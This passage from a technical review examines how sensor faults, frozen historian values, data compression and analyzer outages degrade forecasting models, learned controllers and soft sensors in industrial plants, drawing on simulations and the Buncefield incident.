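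The eight fault scenarios are a constant offset, reduced amplitude, noise, spikes, stuck readings, missing data and two distortions of timing. Severity ranges from zero to a fixed maximum, which is 0.75 standard deviations for the offset and 7.5 for a spike. More severe faults also affect more channels, up to half of them, except in the missing data scenario, which affects every channel.

The suite reports three scores for each model:

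- the mean squared error on clean data
- the error under the model's worst fault, divided by its clean error
- the error under that worst fault itself

A single score, such as the ratio of error under a fault to error on clean data, would mislead because a poor forecast can look robust. On the freeway data, a naive forecast that repeats the previous day has an error of 1.270 on clean data and 1.537 under its worst fault, a ratio of only 1.21. But its clean error is much higher than that of PatchTST, a transformer neural network, which is 0.453.

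PatchTST was the most accurate model on the clean freeway data, but faults multiplied the error of only one other model by more. ModernTCN, a convolutional network with a clean error of 0.575, was more accurate than PatchTST under each model's worst fault. On clean wind-turbine data, two models slightly outperformed a small recurrent network, but the recurrent network had the lowest error under faults. Engineers usually choose a model by its clean error, so they may choose one that is less accurate when a sensor fails.

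The most harmful fault also depended on the task. Noise and other wrong values did the most damage on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where the models forecast one quantity. Stuck or missing readings tended to do the most damage on the other two datasets, where the models forecast every channel. When the researchers had the models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, wrong values did the most damage there too.

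None of the seven methods for improving robustness helped in every case. Training on deliberately difficult inputs, for example, reduced the relative damage on the air-quality and wind-turbine data but increased it on the freeway data. RevIN rescales each window of readings by its own average and spread, then reverses the scaling in the forecast. On the freeway data, it reduced the average error on clean data by 0.063 but raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071. The scaling may be part of the reason, because it subtracts a constant offset from the input but adds it back to the forecast, and a large spike changes the scale of the whole window.

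SensorFault-Bench tests forecasting rather than closed-loop control, so a wrong forecast doesn't change the future values. In a plant, the controller would act on the forecast and change the process, and the next readings would reflect both the fault and the controller's response. Because the suite excludes this feedback, a model's score is little help in predicting how far a plant would move from its setpoint.

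The difference between obvious faults, such as missing readings, and silent faults, where wrong readings look valid, matters here too. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) removed recent readings from the input of a learned wastewater model. A short outage of one sensor raised the ammonium error by 2.2%. The longest outage, which affected several sensors, raised the ammonium error by 6.3% and the nitrate error by 9.6%. These increases are small, but the outage tests did not include silent faults.

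### Closed-loop experiments

The clearest closed-loop evidence of harm comes from buildings. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) simulated building cooling in California in August. Its standard learned controller was a deep Q-network, which picks the action with the highest estimated long-term value. The controller set the air flow every 15 minutes and had to keep the rooms between 19 and 24 °C.

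The simulation produced a temperature reading every minute. Each reading had a set probability of being replaced by a random value between 10 and 40 °C. The table shows how often the true temperature then left the comfort range. The four-zone figures are averages over the zones.

| Probability of a false reading | Violations, one zone | Violations, four zones | Energy cost, four zones |
|---|---|---|---|
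| 0 | 0.08% | 0.7% | 258 |
| 0.1 | 1.18% | 5.1% | 246 |
| 0.2 | 2.18% | 11.5% | 235 |
| 0.4 | 3.59% | 22.2% | 221 |
| 0.6 | 5.90% | 38.4% | 198 |
| 0.8 | 11.19% | 48.1% | 188 |

The faults degraded control more in the four-zone building, probably because one network used all four temperatures. If each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the four is wrong 34% of the time. The energy cost fell by 27% between the first and last rows, so a manager who watched only the energy bill would have seen an improvement.

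Xu and colleagues also tested faults lasting up to five minutes and concluded that these do more damage than isolated one-minute faults. When faults had a 0.1 probability of starting at each step, the average violation rate in the four-zone building was 29% with five-minute faults and 5.1% with one-minute faults. But the five-minute faults also made more readings wrong, about 40% instead of 10%. One-minute faults with a probability of 0.4, which are a fairer comparison, gave a violation rate of 22%, so the longer faults still did more harm, but by a much smaller margin. Even the longest faults ended before the next 15-minute decision, and none resembled a small bias that remains for months.

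In Saad Saoud's simulation, by contrast, eight times the normal drift had little effect on air quality, energy use or comfort. By the end of the 30 simulated days, drift of that size produces a typical error of about 260 parts per million (ppm), roughly a quarter of the 1,000 ppm threshold. It raised the share of wrong decisions from 2.59% to 7.00% for the controller with raw readings, but energy use rose by only 0.3%, and a comfort score out of 100 fell by less than 0.1.

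The errors partly cancelled, as mentioned earlier. The air in the rooms also responded slowly, and an error changed the controller's decision only when it moved the reading across the threshold. The choice of measure also mattered, because even the ideal controller reduced the share of time above 1,000 ppm only from 48% to 41%, which left little room for a fault to make that figure worse.

The controllers in this simulation were simple threshold rules with two ventilation rates. A learned policy that adjusts several valves continuously could respond to the same drift at every step. The result shows that wrong decisions don't always lead to bad outcomes, but not that learned controllers tolerate drift.

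Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control Under Unknown Perturbations*, used reinforcement learning to point a simulated satellite's antenna at a target. They trained a separate policy for each sensor fault. One policy coped with random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second, in the gyroscope, which measures how fast the satellite turns. Another policy failed when the gyroscope instead had a constant bias of the same typical size, drawn anew for each run.

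The third case was random-walk drift at three levels, and the policy handled only the smallest. After 2,500 seconds, the length of some of the tests, the three levels produce typical errors of about 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 degrees per second. The drift the policy could handle was therefore about one-twentieth the size of the noise.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training included too few runs for the policy to learn the range of possible biases. The type of error probably matters too. Noise pushes the satellite back and forth, and the satellite's inertia averages out the pushes, whereas a bias always pushes in the same direction.

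In the same study, a large constant error did not reduce pointing performance. Another policy controlled a satellite whose attitude reading was off by 15, 18 and 21 degrees about the three axes and whose turning forces had random errors. It kept the antenna within 10 degrees of the target 98.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a policy with no faults. The policy could learn to compensate for the offset because it was the same in every training run, whereas the gyroscope bias changed from run to run, so the policy had to work out its size each time.

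Research on stormwater control found a similar result for noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Data for Real-Time Stormwater System Control*, Saliba, Bowes and colleagues (2020) trained policies to operate three valves in a simulated drainage system, using rainfall records from Norfolk, Virginia. Compared with leaving the valves open, the learned control reduced flooding by 69% with exact data and by 73% when the water-level data had random errors of up to 10% in both training and testing.

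The researchers say the difference may be variation between training runs. In one storm, the policies with noisy data also moved valves rapidly between fully closed and fully open, which could wear out real equipment. Saliba and colleagues leave failed or erroneous sensors to future work, but describe the danger of a controller that keeps filling a pond because a faulty sensor shows a low level.

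Two other studies are more favourable to learned control. *Evaluation of uncertain signals' impact on deep reinforcement learning-based real-time control strategy* (2022) simulated systematic and random errors in the water levels of an urban drainage system. The learned controller's performance varied 15% to 82% less than that of a conventional rule-based controller. This is direct evidence that a learned controller can be less sensitive to systematic error than the rules it replaces, although performance that varies little can still be poor.

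*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) tested a learned controller with road sensors that failed in bursts, about 16% of the time overall, and with a sensor that read zero for two hours. A zero is a plausible reading, since a lane can be empty. The learned controller's performance fell slightly, but it still did better than conventional controllers that had correct data.

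Closed-loop tests of learned controllers with faulty sensors are rare, and the ones covered here are all simulations of buildings, drainage, traffic or a satellite. The closest chemical-process case appears to be Turan and Jäschke's distillation column, where the training runs include constant measurement errors but no sensor that drifts or sticks partway through a run.

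## Frozen and stale values from instruments, networks and historians

A flat line on a trend chart may be correct, since many plants run steadily for hours. If the real quantity is changing, the fault can be in the instrument, the data link or the historian, and the line looks much the same in each case.

A stuck instrument keeps sending a valid signal, so every computer in the plant receives the same wrong number. When a data link breaks, the receiving program may hold the last value it got, so a learned controller on a separate computer has a stale reading while the DCS still has the correct one. A historian may also skip readings that changed too little to be worth storing, which makes the archive flat even though the live value is right everywhere.

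| Cause | Reading in the DCS | Input to the learned controller | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck instrument | Frozen | Frozen | Flat |
| Broken link to the controller | Moving | Frozen | Moving, if the historian has its own link |
| Change too small to store | Moving slightly | Moving slightly | Flat, or a straight slope |

Timestamps do not always expose a broken link. AVEVA's PI System, a widely used historian, collects values through a program called an interface. AVEVA's *How does the interface handle ExcMax for advise points?* covers tags for which the data server sends a value only when it changes. If no value arrives within a set time, the interface sends the old one again with a later timestamp. When that time is 5 seconds but the server reads the plant only every 10, the archive receives a value stamped at 5 seconds that nobody measured, and it may be wrong. According to AVEVA's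 *Exception reporting attributes*, the interface also resends the old value with a later timestamp if the connection drops without the interface detecting it.

### How a historian discards readings

A live reading passes through two filters before it reaches the PI archive. The first, exception reporting, runs in the interface and ignores values that stay within a set distance of the last one it sent. The second, swinging-door compression, runs in the historian and drops values that lie close to a straight line. Bristol patented this method in the 1980s under the title *Data compression for display and storage*.

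In this example, an interface receives eight temperature readings, one per minute, with an exception limit of 0.5 °C and a compression limit of 1.0 °C. The historian has already stored reading 1, which is 150.0 °C. Readings 2 and 3 are within 0.5 °C of reading 1, so the interface holds them back. Reading 4 is 0.6 °C higher than reading 1, so the interface sends it along with reading 3. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* explains that the interface includes the previous value so that the compression test can decide whether the archive needs it. Readings 5 to 8 each differ from the one before by more than 0.5 °C, so the interface sends them all, and only reading 2 is lost at this stage.

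In AVEVA's *Compression testing*, the compression test uses the last stored value, the latest value received (the snapshot) and the new value. The historian draws two lines, called doors, from the stored value, one passing 1.0 °C above the snapshot and the other 1.0 °C below it. If the new value falls between the doors, the historian can drop the snapshot, because a straight line from the stored value to the new one passes within 1.0 °C of the snapshot. Until the historian stores another point, the gap between the doors can only narrow.

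1. Reading 1 is stored and reading 3, 149.6 °C at minute 2, is the snapshot. The doors have slopes of −0.7 and +0.3 °C per minute.
2. Reading 4 arrives. Its slope from reading 1 is 0.6/3 = 0.2, which lies between the doors, so the historian drops reading 3. Reading 4 becomes the snapshot and the doors narrow to −0.13 and +0.3.
3. Reading 5 has a slope of 2.0/4 = 0.5, outside the doors. The historian stores reading 4 and starts again from there, with doors at +0.4 and +2.4.
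4. Reading 6 has a slope of 1.1 from reading 4. The historian drops reading 5, and the doors narrow to +0.6 and +1.6.
5. Reading 7 has a slope of 1.0. The historian drops reading 6, and the doors narrow to +0.67 and +1.33.
6. Reading 8 has a slope of only 0.3, so the historian stores reading 7 and keeps reading 8 as the snapshot.

When someone later requests a value for every minute, the historian fills the gaps by interpolating along straight lines between the points it kept.

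| Reading | Minute | Live value (°C) | What happened to it | Value restored later (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150.0 | Stored | 150.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 150.2 | Dropped by the interface | 150.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 149.6 | Dropped by compression | 150.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 150.6 | Stored | 150.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 152.0 | Dropped by compression | 151.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 152.8 | Dropped by compression | 152.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 153.6 | Stored | 153.6 |
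| 8 | 7 | 151.8 | Kept as the snapshot | 151.8 |

Every restored value is within 0.8 °C of the live value, but the change from one restored value to the next can be wrong, even in direction. Between minutes 1 and 2, the live temperature fell by 0.6 °C while the restored temperature rose by 0.2 °C.

Real settings are often coarser. AVEVA's *ExcDev, ExcDevPercent, ExcMax, and ExcMin* gives 1% of the instrument's span as a typical exception limit. For the thermocouple in the first section, which covers 50 to 250 °C, the limit would be 2 °C.

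Interpolation can mislead people as well as models. A column in Control Global describes a team investigating a sudden reversal of flow at a large compressor. They found flows and temperatures that ramped steadily in the seconds before the event and spent hours trying to find which had moved first. The historian had sampled every 10 seconds and drawn straight lines between the samples. When the team asked for stored values only, the ramps disappeared.

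### What compression does to an analysis

Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) made what appears to be the first systematic study of the problem in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*. They ran swinging-door compression at different strengths on three uncompressed flow signals from BP plants, each sampled every 10 seconds for nearly three hours. They measured the strength as a compression factor, the original amount of data divided by the amount stored.

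At a factor of 10, the effect depended on the signal. One flow oscillated about once every 20 samples, and the restored signal missed some of the swings because the average straight segment lasted longer than half a cycle. Another, from a loop with a sticking valve, stayed at one level and then jumped, and it was preserved well. The third was mostly random noise, much of which was lost.

Compression also reduced the variance of all three signals and shifted their averages. The shifts were a small percentage of the standard deviation, but engineers look for leaks by comparing average flows, so they could suggest a leak that does not exist. Two signals that had passed a test for linear behaviour failed it once the compression factor reached 4, which could send technicians to inspect healthy valves. A standard index of control performance also got worse, because predictable errors worsen it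 and straight lines are predictable.

Thornhill and colleagues concluded that data with a compression factor of 3 or less "may be used with caution". They then examined an archive of 21 tags from Celanese Canada, for which the original readings could not be recovered. Only five tags met the limit, and the factors ran as high as 93.8.

Their test for compression needs only the restored data. On a straight line, each value is the average of its two neighbours, so

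next value − 2 × present value + previous value = 0

The compression factor can be calculated from the number of zeros as n/(n − z), where n is the number of samples and z is the number of zeros. In the example above, the restored column has four zeros among eight values, so the factor is 8/(8 − 4) = 2, which matches the four of eight values the historian kept. Retrieving the data at a longer interval than the original makes the test underestimate compression. If the historian stores 5 of 120 samples taken every 10 seconds, the true factor is 24, but it appears to be 4 in one-minute data.

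More than twenty years later, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025), engineers at Saudi Aramco, returned to the question in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*. They compressed an artificial signal of 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 7.13. The last column below shows their results converted to Thornhill and colleagues' factor.

| Setting | Limit | Points kept | Data reduction | Typical (RMS) error | Compression factor |
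|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moderate": 2% of the signal's range | 0.444 | 257 | 74.3% | 0.474 | 3.9 |
| "Conservative": 10% of the standard deviation | 0.713 | 169 | 83.1% | 0.555 | 5.9 |
| "Aggressive": 25% of the standard deviation | 1.783 | 80 | 92.0% | 1.41 | 12.5 |

All three settings exceed the 2004 limit of 3, including the one labelled conservative, which discards more of this signal than the moderate one does. The errors should be treated with some caution because, at the tightest settings, the typical error is larger than the compression limit. The algorithm described above does not allow this, so the paper's version probably works differently.

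Faqehi and colleagues report that overly aggressive compression made anomaly detection miss 35% of short-lived anomalies and lowered the standard deviation by 8%. They give few details of the anomalies, but it makes sense that compression would hide some of them, since a brief disturbance smaller than the compression limit can leave no trace in the archive.

The paper's forecasting results look better than they are. On a temperature signal, compression cut the mean squared error of linear regression from 0.06 to 0.007 and that of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, from 0.07 to 0.01. (The paper calls these changes a degradation, but its tables show the error falling.) Compression kept only 32 of the signal's 1,000 points, leaving a few straight lines that are easy to forecast. On a vibration signal, which kept 331 points, most models changed little or got slightly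 worse.

Careful settings can do much less harm. Bispo, Edivaldo Junior and Lima, in *Statistical Evaluation of a Data Exception and Compression Algorithm*, tuned both filters for the liquid level in a simulated separation vessel and removed 80% of the data with an accumulated error of 0.000638%. Removing 80% gives a compression factor of about 5, so the limit of 3 is a rough guide that a smooth signal can exceed.

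### Training on the archive and running on live values

A learned controller trained on restored data receives a different signal in operation. In the eight-reading example, the minute-to-minute changes over the first six minutes have a standard deviation of 0.64 °C in the live data and 0.40 °C in the restored data. If the controller divides these changes by the restored data's standard deviation, every live fluctuation enters the model 1.6 times too large. For a well-controlled temperature whose noise stays below the exception limit, the restored data's standard deviation can be close to zero, making the mismatch far worse.

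Interpolation also lets information from the future into the training data. The restored 150.4 °C at minute 2 depends on reading 4, which did not exist until minute 3. A model can learn to extend the line and will score well on other archived data, as the temperature forecasts at Saudi Aramco probably did, but live readings do not contain this future information. Testing the model on a held-back part of the same archive will not reveal the problem, because that part has the same straight lines.

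Engineers can instead set the historian to hold each stored value until the next one. This keeps later readings from affecting earlier values but creates frozen values. The Control Global column gives the example of a tank that fills steadily for eight hours and leaves only two stored points. With holding, the level in the training data stays flat for eight hours and then jumps. A model trained on many such records learns to treat a frozen input as normal.

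Storage is now cheap, and Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues say in *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) that many plants have switched compression off. But the older years in a long extract may still be compressed, so one training set can contain both compressed and uncompressed data from the same sensor. Running the zero-counting test separately on each year would show when compression was switched off.

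### What a frozen input does to a controller

Once a reading freezes, the controller's moves no longer affect it, and feedback stops. A PI controller's next moves depend on where the reading stopped. Suppose a temperature reading freezes at 149.5 °C with a setpoint of 150 °C, the gain is 2% of valve opening per degree, and the integral time is 10 minutes. The integral term then opens the steam valve by 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1 percentage points per minute, or 6 points an hour. A valve that started half open is fully open after a little more than eight hours. If the reading freezes exactly at the setpoint, the valve stays where it is and the controller does not respond to later disturbances.

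A predictive controller can also keep adding steam when a reading is frozen, because it treats the lack of response to each increase as a disturbance and adds more to offset it.

A learned policy often has the recent change in a reading as an input, and a frozen sensor sets that change to zero. Consider a policy for a cooling valve:

valve opening (%) = 50 + 4 × (*T* − 150) + 5 × (rise in *T* over the past 10 minutes)

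where *T* is now the temperature reading. If the reading has risen by 2 °C in ten minutes and stands at 152 °C, the valve is 68% open. The sensor then sticks. Ten minutes later the apparent rise is zero, and the policy has closed the valve to 58% while the process may still be heating up. The inputs match those of a calm period at 152 °C, for which 58% would be a sensible answer.

A PID controller has the same weakness, because its derivative term falls to zero when the reading freezes. But an engineer can find that term in the controller's formula, whereas a neural network's dependence on recent changes may be spread over many inputs.

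### Flatline tests, timestamps and heartbeats

The simplest check for a stuck instrument counts repeated values. The U.S. Integrated Ocean Observing System (U.S. IOOS, 2020) publishes tests for temperature and salinity sensors. Its flatline test marks a reading as suspect if the last three values match to within a set tolerance, and as failed if the last five do. The example tolerance for temperature is 0.05 °C. A second test detects sensors whose readings still vary slightly, for example because debris has wrapped around them. In its example settings, a temperature that varies by less than 0.5 °C over 12 hours is suspect, and one that varies by less than 0.1 °C fails.

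These thresholds suit ocean data, but a good process controller may hold a column's temperature within 0.4 °C all day, and the second test would then mark a healthy sensor as suspect. Coarse resolution makes false alarms more likely. The old input cards described in the first section resolve steps of only about 0.25 °C, so a steady temperature can give the same reading for hours. A longer window reduces false alarms but lets the controller use a stuck sensor for longer. U.S. IOOS leaves the thresholds to local operators for this reason.

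Engineers also need to run flatline tests on live values, because interpolation turns a noisy signal into smooth slopes and exception reporting can make a healthy signal look constant. Even on live data, the test cannot catch old readings that an attacker replays, because those readings still vary.

The usual check for a broken link is the age of the value, calculated as the present time minus its timestamp. U.S. IOOS gives one hour as an example limit. AVEVA's *Find and view stale and bad points* describes a tool that marks a tag as stale after four hours by default. That is far too long for a controller that acts every minute and too short for a laboratory result that arrives once a day. The check fails if software attaches new timestamps to old values, as the PI interface can. AVEVA's *Summary* of that problem advises users who need true readings to have the interface request each value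 on a schedule or to switch off exception reporting.

A heartbeat is a signal that keeps changing while a program is running. The PI interface's heartbeat repeatedly counts from 1 to 15, but AVEVA's *General health status points* warns that it does not show whether the interface is connected to its data source. The count can continue while every measurement is frozen. Beckhoff's *Heartbeat Connection Monitoring* describes a stronger version, in which an outside program sends a signal to a controller, the controller returns it, and the program compares the travel time with the expected maximum. This tests the link in both directions but would not detect a stuck thermocouple.

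Checking a reading against process conditions that should change it avoids many of these false alarms. For example, a constant tank level is normal when the pumps are off but suspicious when liquid is flowing in.

### The Buncefield tank overflow

That comparison was missing at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, in December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), from the British regulators of major hazards, describes how a frozen level reading led to an explosion. People rather than a learned model controlled the filling, but they relied on the gauge as a controller would.

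Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, began to receive petrol on the evening of 10 December, at about 550 m³ per hour according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board. At 03:05 the next morning the level reading stopped rising. All three of the tank's high-level alarms used that reading, which had stuck below their limits, and the supervisors usually relied on the alarms. A separate high-level switch should have shut off the flow, but it failed because the installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in position.

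The Board calculated that the tank was full by about 05:20. Petrol ran down its side and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 06:01. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days.

The same gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and at other times called in the maintenance contractor, who never found the cause. Each repair got the reading moving again but left the fault in place. Staff did not record the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

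A plain flatline test would have been a poor safeguard, since the level in an idle tank is constant for hours. But petrol was flowing into this tank at 550 m³ per hour, which adds about 92 m³, or 1.5% of the tank's capacity, every ten minutes. The depot had closed to road tankers at midnight, so little or no petrol should have been leaving. An alarm that compared the level with the inflow could therefore have sounded around 03:15, two hours before the overflow.

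The supervisors could not easily make the comparison themselves because they had no access to that pipeline's flow readings. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose to about 900 m³ per hour without their knowledge. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level disagreed with the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

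## Analyzer outages and substituted values

A flat signal is normal for many analyzers, the instruments that measure composition or quality. They take a sample, analyze it for several minutes and report one number. *Inferential correction of composition for a distillation analyzer*, a patent, describes an analyzer that holds this number until the next analysis is complete, so the signal from a healthy analyzer looks like a staircase. When the analyzer stops, the last step gets longer, and the control system needs a substituted value to replace the missing result.

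### How an analyzer works in a loop

A gas chromatograph injects a small sample into a stream of carrier gas, which pushes the sample through a long, narrow tube. The components of the sample travel at different speeds, so they reach a detector at different times. The instrument calculates each component's concentration from the size of the detector's signal.

The sample first has to get there. A probe draws it from the process pipe, and a sample line carries it through filters and pressure regulators to the analyzer. McMillan and Weiner, in *Gas Chromatographs Rule*, give a formula for the total delay:

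dead time = transport time + 1.5 × cycle time + 0.5 × multiplex time

The cycle time counts one and a half times because the result arrives at the end of the analysis and then stays in use for another cycle, which adds half a cycle to its age on average. The multiplex time is the time the analyzer spends on other streams. McMillan and Weiner interviewed an analyzer specialist who has one chromatograph that serves up to five furnaces in turn. With a transport time of 2 minutes and a cycle of 10 minutes, the dead time is 17 minutes for a single stream and 37 minutes for five.

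*Fault tolerant control for a dearomatisation process* (Sourander, Vermasvuori and colleagues, 2009) describes a unit at the Naantali refinery in Finland that removes aromatic compounds from solvents. One analyzer takes about 2 minutes to measure the temperature at which the product ignites, and another takes about 40 minutes to measure its boiling points. Between results, the plant's predictive controller relies on its own model, which it automatically adjusts to match the analyzers. A slow analyzer fault therefore also distorts the model's predictions, and the controller moves the plant to the wrong conditions.

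Analyzers also stop for checks and repairs. In a validation run, a valve switches the inlet from the process to a cylinder of gas with a known composition, and the control system should ignore the results until the valve switches back. A 1971 survey reproduced in Nichols's *PAT System Reliability* put maintenance at 145 working hours a year for a gas chromatograph and 29 for a pH analyzer. Modern instruments can need less. According to Chemical Processing's *Minimize Gas Chromatograph Downtime*, a chromatograph often runs for 18 months or more without maintenance if its sample is clean and dry, but sample systems inside production units need frequent attention.

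Staffing limits how quickly technicians can service analyzers. Control Global reported that the Texas City refinery had about 1,500 analyzers and fewer than 40 people to service them. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, that is less than 48 hours per analyzer per year.

Uptime alone does not show how useful an analyzer is to a plant, because an analyzer that runs 98% of the time is of little use if the operators have stopped trusting it. *Analyser systems* (2016), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, advises plants to also record how often a control loop is in manual because operators doubt the analyzer's data.

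### How analyzers fail

In Nichols's example of a typical service call, an operator notices that a reading has been steady for several minutes when the process should be varying. The technician finds a needle valve in the sample system plugged with catalyst particles and tar. The analyzer works properly, but it keeps analysing the same trapped material. Swagelok Kansas City's *Process Analyzers* attributes 80% of analyzer downtime to the sample system. The figure dates from 1986, and the company, which sells sampling equipment, calls it "lore".

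An exact repeat of an old result may mean that the analyzer's program has stopped or that its link to the control system has broken, leaving the last number in place. Results from trapped material, by contrast, usually still vary slightly because of detector noise, so a flatline test with a tight tolerance can miss them.

The control system can also use readings of calibration gas as if they were readings of process gas. Suppose a product contains 5.0% of an impurity and the calibration gas contains 2.0%. If the control system keeps using the analyzer's readings during a validation run, the impurity appears to fall by 3 percentage points, and the controller lets more of it into the product. A leaking valve is harder to notice because it can produce a plausible reading. If calibration gas makes up a tenth of the sample, the analyzer reports 4.7%, and the error lasts as long as the leak.

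Mistakes in the settings have similar effects. Digital Refining's *Digitalisation for improved operations* gives the example of someone disabling the correction for temperature or pressure. A failed component is usually easier to deal with, because the instrument's diagnostics identify it.

### How a soft sensor fills the gaps

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a slow or missing measurement from faster ones, such as the temperatures and pressures in a distillation column. Siang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which over 90% of industrial soft sensors in Japan used linear methods. If the estimates are reliable, engineers can use the soft sensor as the measuring device in a control loop, as *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes.

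The estimate gradually departs from the true value as the feed, the equipment or the input sensors change. Plants therefore correct it with results from the analyzer or the laboratory:

new correction = (1 − λ) × old correction + λ × (analyzer result − raw estimate)

The control system adds the correction to the raw estimate. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each new result counts. Rockwell Automation's *Lab Bias Tab* describes a commercial product that works the same way, applying only a fraction of each laboratory error. The fraction represents the plant's "trust" in the sample.

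A high λ corrects the estimate quickly but passes on the errors of individual results. Quelhas and Pinto show in *Soft sensor models* that full correction (λ = 1) brings the average error to zero but doubles the error variance. They suggest a weight of one half as a compromise when both effects matter equally. If the errors are independent, the formula above gives a variance increase of only about 18% for λ = 0.3.

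The raw estimate in the formula must be the one from when the sample was taken. If the estimate rises by 0.2 per hour and the laboratory takes three hours, comparing the result with the present estimate would create a false deviation of 0.6. Siang and colleagues describe a common solution, in which the operator flips a switch when taking the sample and the control system stores the estimate from that moment. The operator can later reject an implausible result. The stored estimate may still not match the sample if someone flips the switch too early or too late, or if a long sample line still contains old material.

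King, in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, objects to correcting the estimate after every laboratory result. Applying a typical weight of 0.35 to each difference between laboratory and estimate adds random laboratory error to the estimate, and still makes only 92% of a needed correction after six results. King instead keeps a running total of the differences. Random differences leave the total roughly level, while a bias gives it a steady slope equal to the correction needed.

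### When the analyzer repeats an old result

Suppose the impurity rises from 5.0 to 5.6 and the soft sensor follows it correctly, but the analyzer is stuck at 5.0. With λ = 0.3 and an initial correction of zero, each repeated analyzer result pulls the corrected estimate further below 5.6.

| Repeated results | Correction | Corrected estimate | Share of the rise hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.60 | 0% |
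| 1 | −0.18 | 5.42 | 30% |
| 3 | −0.39 | 5.21 | 66% |
| 10 | −0.58 | 5.02 | 97% |

With a 10-minute cycle, a correct estimate becomes almost as wrong as the analyzer within 100 minutes. King's method would not help, because a stuck analyzer produces the same steady slope as a genuine bias. After six results, the method would apply the full correction of −0.6.

The table assumes that the controller does nothing. If the controller has a setpoint of 5.0 and responds fully after the first repeated result, it lowers the impurity until the corrected estimate reads 5.0. The impurity then settles at 5.18, and the correction stops changing because the estimate and the analyzer both read 5.0.

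A result stuck away from the setpoint is more dangerous. If the analyzer repeats 4.8, the corrected estimate cannot match both 4.8 and the setpoint of 5.0. Each result lowers the correction by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the controller lets the impurity rise by the same amount to compensate. After ten results the impurity is 5.6, while the operator's screen shows an estimate of 5.0 and an analyzer reading of 4.8. The rise continues until the controller reaches a limit or someone intervenes.

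Engineers can reduce this risk by updating the correction only when the analyzer signals a new result. King also recommends this, but to avoid the staircase shape of the analyzer's signal. With this method, the updates stop if the analyzer's program halts, but continue if a plugged line leaves the analyzer producing new results from old material. An alarm on the size of the correction covers both cases. With a limit of 0.3, it would sound after the second repeated result, when the correction reaches −0.31.

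### Deciding which instrument is wrong

When the analyzer and the soft sensor disagree, either can be at fault. *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Efficient Operation* (Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues, 2003) describes rules for deciding which, developed at an ethylene plant in Oita, Japan. The plant's soft sensor estimates an impurity from present and past values of 17 process variables, and a separate test checks whether these inputs resemble the training data. When the disagreement is large, the engineers treat the analyzer, a chromatograph, as faulty if the inputs pass this test and suspect the soft sensor if they don't.

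The relative error of the estimate was below 10% for almost all of roughly 2,500 hours across three periods. The exception was about 100 hours when operators had changed the conditions considerably because of a plant problem, and the test correctly showed that the estimate was unreliable. But if an input sensor had a small bias, the inputs might still resemble the training data, and following the rules could send a technician to a working chromatograph instead of the biased sensor.

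At Naantali, Sourander and colleagues compared the analyzers with several data-based models and reported a fault only when all the models detected it. They also suppressed alarms for a time after a change of feed, because a timing mismatch of a few minutes between a result and the estimate it was compared with could look like a fault. Waiting for certainty was risky with a 40-minute analyzer, so the controller gave the analyzer less weight as soon as a fault seemed likely. Operators could easily reverse this if there was no fault. In the example above, reducing λ from 0.3 to 0.05 would cut the amount hidden after three results from 0.39 to 0.09.

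Soft-sensor accuracy varies widely between plants. In *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, Chen, Castillo and colleagues, including Dow Chemical engineers, tested a soft sensor for 15 months on an industrial process with three distillation columns. Its average error was 15.8% without maintenance and 12.9% with ten updates. Updating at every sample reduced the error to 11.6%, but the model's coefficients swung back and forth and some changed sign. The team assumed that the laboratory results were correct, so a faulty laboratory instrument could have triggered an unnecessary update.

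Some analyzers are less accurate than the models that replace them. *A Hybrid Data-Driven Approach for the Optimization of an Industrial Alkylation Unit* (Fáber, Ľubuský and Paulen, 2026) studies an unreliable isobutane analyzer at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. The analyzer's typical error against laboratory samples was 0.556 in standardized units. A linear model trained on a simulator and corrected with laboratory data had an error of 0.383. An uncorrected neural network trained on the same simulator matched the simulation far better than the linear model did, but its error on the plant was 1.33. Only 18 laboratory samples were available for training and testing together, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Four of the substitute model's six inputs also come from online analyzers, so another outage could disable the model too.

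*Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compared six advanced soft sensors for a refinery's catalytic cracking unit with a three-input reference model. The advanced sensors were slightly more accurate on average. But when operating conditions changed near the end of the test, they all drifted away from the measurements, while the reference model continued to perform well.

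### Comparing the substitutes

Suppose the analyzer fails while the true impurity is rising by 0.1 per hour, and the plant can tolerate an error of 0.3. The laboratory takes a sample every eight hours and needs two hours to analyse it. The soft sensor has a typical error of 0.2 after its last correction.

| Substitute | Error in this example | How long it remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Last good value | 0.1 after one hour, 0.8 after eight | Three hours |
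| Corrected model estimate | About 0.2 at first | Until the feed, the equipment or an input sensor changes |
| Laboratory value | 0.2 on arrival, 1.0 just before the next result | One hour after arrival |
| Fixed default | The gap between the default and the true value | As long as that gap is acceptable |

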